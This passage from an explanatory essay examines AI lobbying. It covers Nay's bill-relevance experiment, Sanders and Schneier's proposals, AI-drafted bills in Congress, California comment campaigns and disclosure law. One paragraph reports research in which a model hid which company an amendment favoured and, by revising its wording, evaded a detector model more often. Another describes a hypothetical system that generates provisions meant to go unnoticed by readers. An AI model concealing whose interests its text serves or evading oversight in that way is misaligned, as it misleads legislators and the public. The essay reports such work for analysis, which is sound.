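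They also give law a smaller role than Nay does. Nay thinks law should be the core framework for alignment, with ethics in a supporting role, while they see it as a lower bound, necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only a small part of what a community values and can be deeply unjust. They say that a well-aligned AI would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. To recognize such laws, an AI needs another source of values, which could also help it notice when lobbying has distorted a statute. The more an AI relies on sources other than law, the less AI lobbying can damage its values.

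An AI trained today would also have some protection, because most of the statutes and court decisions it would learn from are older than AI lobbying. Developers could give this older material more weight, but they would then lose one of the main advantages Nay claims for law, that it keeps up with changing values. Nay also suggests weighting each law by how well it expresses what people think, which he calls an open research problem. Using this approach to correct for lobbying would be hard without good records of which people or AI systems had influenced each bill.

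### Learning law without making it

Nay proposes that AI should learn the law but never make it. If making law means voting on it, only people can make law in Congress, so an AI could lobby, or even write an entire bill for a member to introduce, without breaking this rule.

Nay therefore defines law-making more broadly. *Law Informs Code* includes proposing legislation as well as enacting it, and version 1 of the essay adds drafting. But this definition may be too broad, since it could rule out a legislative aide asking a chatbot to tidy up a clause. Such help is easy to accept, even for Nay. His own article recommends reducing AI's impact on law-making, but according to a footnote, GPT-3.5 wrote its last paragraph.

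Kolt and colleagues suggest that humans should make consequential legal decisions and be able to intervene when AI takes part in law-making. Legislators can already disregard any letter they receive, but that doesn't help much if the letters have shaped their idea of what the public wants.

A more useful line might depend on who decides what to ask for. When a company's staff choose the position and AI only writes the letter, a person is responsible for the request and others can question that person about it. If AI also chooses the position, it may request a change that nobody had wanted. This line wouldn't stop powerful companies from getting their way, but it would address drift. Nay's program already crossed this line, because the model decided which bills mattered and, in the original Alkermes letter, what the company wanted.

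## How was the paper received, and has AI lobbying arrived?

Early news coverage was mainly about whether a chatbot could do a lobbyist's job. Vice reported that ChatGPT had "an aptitude for corporate lobbying", although Nay had tested text-davinci-003. Vice gave the figures from the paper's first version, 75.3% accuracy overall and 78.7% on confident answers, but left out the 71% that anyone can get by always answering "no", which made the result look much more impressive than it was. The Decoder's *Text-to-law* named the right model and gave the final version's figures along with the baseline. But it described the test as covering "the entire lobbying value chain", when Nay had scored only how well the models recognized relevant bills.

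Nay also shared his blog post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss risks from AI. A reader worried that warning about AI lobbying might prompt someone to build it. Nay replied that it was worth the risk to get people thinking about lobbying disclosure law, and that well-funded interest groups were more likely than ordinary citizens to discover the method without his help. The reader agreed, and Nay was probably right. By 2025 at least two American companies were advertising AI for advocacy campaigns, a product obvious enough that they probably didn't need his essay to think of it.

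A commenter later told Nay that opinion pieces in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had cited his example. The *Post* article can't have, because the commenter's link dates it to 6 December 2022, four weeks before Nay's paper came out. The *Times* essay, Sanders and Schneier's *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, appeared on 15 January 2023, so Nay could have influenced it, but the text on Schneier's website doesn't mention him. Their follow-up, *We Don't Need to Reinvent Our Democracy to Save It from AI*, refers to "at least one group of researchers" testing AI that finds and advocates for bills. That fits Nay's work, except that he was the only author.

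Legal researchers made more use of Nay's data, which became part of LegalBench, than of his argument.

### Choosing whom to persuade

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, were less worried about AI writing letters than about AI choosing where to send them. In the *Times* essay they describe a system that combines ChatGPT's writing with a model of the political network. It could, for example, work out which member of Congress has the most leverage over corporate taxation and concentrate on undecided members of the relevant committee. As the bill approached a floor vote, it would switch to members of the majority party. It might also find legislators who have influence with the leadership but whom few lobbyists approach, or estimate how large a donation would win over an outside group those legislators listen to.

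Such a system would fix an obvious weakness in Nay's program, which always wrote to the bill's sponsor. But it would need much more than a language model and a paragraph of instructions. Sanders and Schneier did not test whether anyone could build it.

They were less hopeful than Nay that cheaper lobbying would favor nonprofits and ordinary citizens. They saw accessibility as the biggest potential benefit, but expected the most powerful institutions to gain more, because lobbying still requires money for campaign contributions, which AI can help direct but not provide, and insiders with access to legislators.

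*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published in March 2023, considers what an AI lobbyist might ask for. It focuses on "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small provisions that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways that are hard to notice. McKay compared 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009 with the positions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some of the groups' comments had become amendments almost directly, and that donations to senators on the committee were associated with a better chance of an amendment passing.

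Sanders and Schneier imagined a three-part system for producing such provisions. A language model would generate huge numbers of small changes to a bill and estimate whether a human reader would notice what each one did. A second model would calculate how much each change was worth to the client. A third would plan how to get the best ones passed. Nay's relevance task is a crude version of the second part, since it covers only whether a bill could affect a company, not by how much or in which direction.

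Nay and several co-authors later tested something close to the first part. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, they had one model draft amendments that favored a particular company while another tried to identify the company. Letting the first model revise its wording raised the rate at which it escaped detection by up to 40 percentage points. This suggests that models can hide who benefits from an amendment, at least from other models of the time, though a committee's lawyers or a rival company's lobbyists might be harder to fool.

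Sanders and Schneier have since become somewhat less alarmed. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), they argue that the risks of AI-written law are real but "not dramatically different from what we endure today". Lobbyists already give legislators free research and draft text, and state legislatures with the fewest resources borrow the most text from others. An AI tool could do the work of several extra staff members in a small office, which might then depend less on lobbyists. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, a summary of their book *Rewiring Democracy*, they expect AI to help those in power tighten their control, but also to help labor unions and little-known candidates challenge them.

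The best reason in these essays to doubt Nay's pessimism is that legislators could get help from AI instead of lobbyists. However, a legislator who accepts a draft from an oil company's lobbyist knows whose interests it serves, but may not know if a chatbot's draft is biased. The unintended drift that Nay feared could therefore happen without any lobbying.

### Do legislators answer machine-written letters?

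Nay didn't test whether his letters would influence legislators. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University had studied a related question in a 2020 experiment, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023). They had students write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

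Legislators' response rate was slightly lower for the AI-written emails, by about 2 percentage points overall. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, the AI-written emails got slightly more replies, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their response rate was lower, but by only about 4 points.

Kreps and Kriner measured credibility by replies, assuming that a busy office wouldn't answer an obviously robotic message. This seems reasonable, but a reply doesn't mean that the legislator changed their mind or even read the email. The human emails were also fairly easy to match, because students wrote them for an experiment and may have left out the local details that real constituents include. Some legislators said afterwards that they look for such details, and a few represent districts so small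 that they can spot a fake from the sender's name. One AI-written email was easy to spot because it included the line "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father".

GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, which rarely make mistakes like that, so legislators probably can't recognize AI-written mail from its style alone any better now. But this matters less for Nay's letters, which openly come from a company, than for mail from supposed constituents. A company's letter has to persuade through its arguments, and response rates don't measure whether it does.

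Kreps and Kriner expected legislators to trust their mail less and rely more on polls and town meetings. That would limit the influence of AI-written mail, but genuine constituents would also lose one of the easiest ways to be heard.

### AI-drafted bills in Congress

In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation. Its reporter spoke to eight people who work or have worked with the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' proposals into statutory language (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). One person who had advised the office said its lawyers now spend longer fixing an AI-written draft than they would spend writing the bill themselves. Four congressional staffers said using AI for drafting was becoming routine.

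Even small mistakes can have large effects. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, a former head of the office said a model can't determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction or a grant. Some drafts define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program. Others cite existing statutes incorrectly.

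How much of the office's workload comes from AI is unclear. Requests for legislation were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying'*, which is consistent with AI adding to the workload. But the office was already busy. Stan reports that it prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and that by 2025 it had 59% more lawyers than in 2019 and 2020. Some of that growth probably has nothing to do with chatbots.

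Most of this isn't lobbying, because a person chooses the policy. When a staffer asks Claude to write a bill that a member wants, AI supplies the wording. A conservative group of House Republicans went further in January 2026, using its own AI tool, the "Byrd Bot", to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool generates text that complies with the Senate's rule on what a budget bill may contain, but the members still decided what to ask for.

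The drafts from outside groups are closer to what Nay had in mind. Lobbyists have long offered legislators draft text, and AI now lets an organization without a specialist lawyer do the same. Published accounts don't include these groups' identities or how much of their wording reaches a finished bill, so it isn't clear whether companies are among the main users. The House lawyers do provide a human check on whether a bill does what its sponsor wants, but it isn't their job to judge whether that goal is a good one.

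Engadget also notes a subtler problem, which is that staffers who use AI to write a bill may not learn the subject, as they would have to if they wrote it themselves. This blurs the distinction between wording and policy, because drafting a clause often forces the drafter to decide what it should do. If no one in the office has thought about a clause, it only loosely expresses human intentions, even though a person asked the AI to write it.

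### Mass comment campaigns in California

Unlike bill drafting and Nay's letters, campaigns that send thousands of emails in other people's names depend on giving officials the impression that many people care.

In the best-known recent case, the board of Southern California's air regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, according to a *Los Angeles Times* story that Government Technology ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026). The consultant who hired CiviClick is also a partner at a large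 lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He didn't say who had paid for the campaign.

When the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, only five replied. Two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them. Five replies can't show how many of the 20,000 emails were genuine, especially since people surprised by the question may be more likely to answer. But there were other bad signs, such as an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency itself had written (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*).

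It isn't clear that AI wrote any of these emails. CiviClick's chief executive denied using it in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. An environmental campaigner told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial, and advocates have asked prosecutors to investigate. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought they had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened legal action against bans or penalties on gas appliances and, according to the consultant, nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules.

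There have been similar complaints elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline that were sent through CiviClick, then learned that the constituents named on them hadn't written them. The San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator received emails opposing its rules from a campaign run by Speak4, another company that advertises AI. Ten of the people named as senders denied any involvement.

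The money behind the Bay Area campaign is also hard to trace. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid a software company that uses AI, and at least 85 letters came from that company. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that, according to lobbying disclosures, the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the council was campaigning against the rules. Neither Chevron nor the council said what the payment was for. The regulator's staff recommended delaying one of the rules by a year.

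If people's names appeared on letters they never approved, the main wrong was impersonation. The net neutrality campaigns of 2017 also impersonated people, and they did it without AI.

### What disclosure law reveals

Much less is known about how often professional lobbyists use AI to write to legislators, the task Nay tested. As Sanders and Schneier note, companies already sell AI tools for analyzing legislation, which is the first half of Nay's program. Lobbyists' letters are mostly private, and federal law doesn't require anyone to disclose who or what wrote them.

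The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organizations with their own lobbyists, to register with Congress. In their quarterly reports, they list the issues and bills they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, their lobbyists, and roughly how much they earned or spent. They don't have to name the legislators they contacted or publish their letters, and the forms have no questions about AI.

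The bigger problem may be the Act's definition of a lobbyist. It covers only people who make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Organizations with in-house lobbyists also don't have to register if they spend less than a threshold on lobbying, which has been $16,000 a quarter since 2025. Both tests rely on heavy lobbying taking a lot of time or money. A company's general counsel who works 40 hours a week and needs 15 minutes to check and sign each AI-written letter could send about 400 letters to members of Congress in a quarter before reaching the 20% limit. If nobody else at the company lobbied and it hired no outside firm, the Act wouldn't require anyone to disclose the letters.

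On the forum, a reader asked Nay whether a duty to disclose AI use would be practical when no one can reliably detect it. Nay answered that dealing with the problem fully would take new legislation, and that he knew of no proposals. Sanders and Schneier would avoid the detection problem by applying the same rules whether or not a lobbyist used AI. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, they suggest that within a few days of a meeting, lobbyists should publish a summary of what they asked for and why they think it serves the general interest. They also want tougher penalties for organizations that benefit from AI-assisted impersonation of constituents.

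A record of requests seems more useful than a label for AI-written letters. So many people now use AI for writing that most letters might soon carry the label, and legislators would learn almost nothing from it. The record would show which companies had asked for a provision, and could also help AI developers correct for lobbying.

California's SB 1159, which became law on 30 September 2026 according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), provides that AI systems aren't "persons" or "members of the public" under several state laws, including those on open meetings and rule-making. A California Legislature analysis cites the CiviClick emails as background to the bill. The original bill also covered the Political Reform Act of 1974, California's main law on lobbying and campaign finance, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). But the final version doesn't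 amend that act, judging by the list of changed sections in LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

The law lets people use AI to write their own comments, which a California State Assembly analysis says can be especially valuable for people with disabilities. It gives agencies a reason to disregard comments that come from a machine, but agencies must first identify them, and the disputed emails in Southern California carried people's names. The law also wouldn't stop a company from sending letters like the ones Nay's program wrote for Alkermes, because a human lawyer would sign them.
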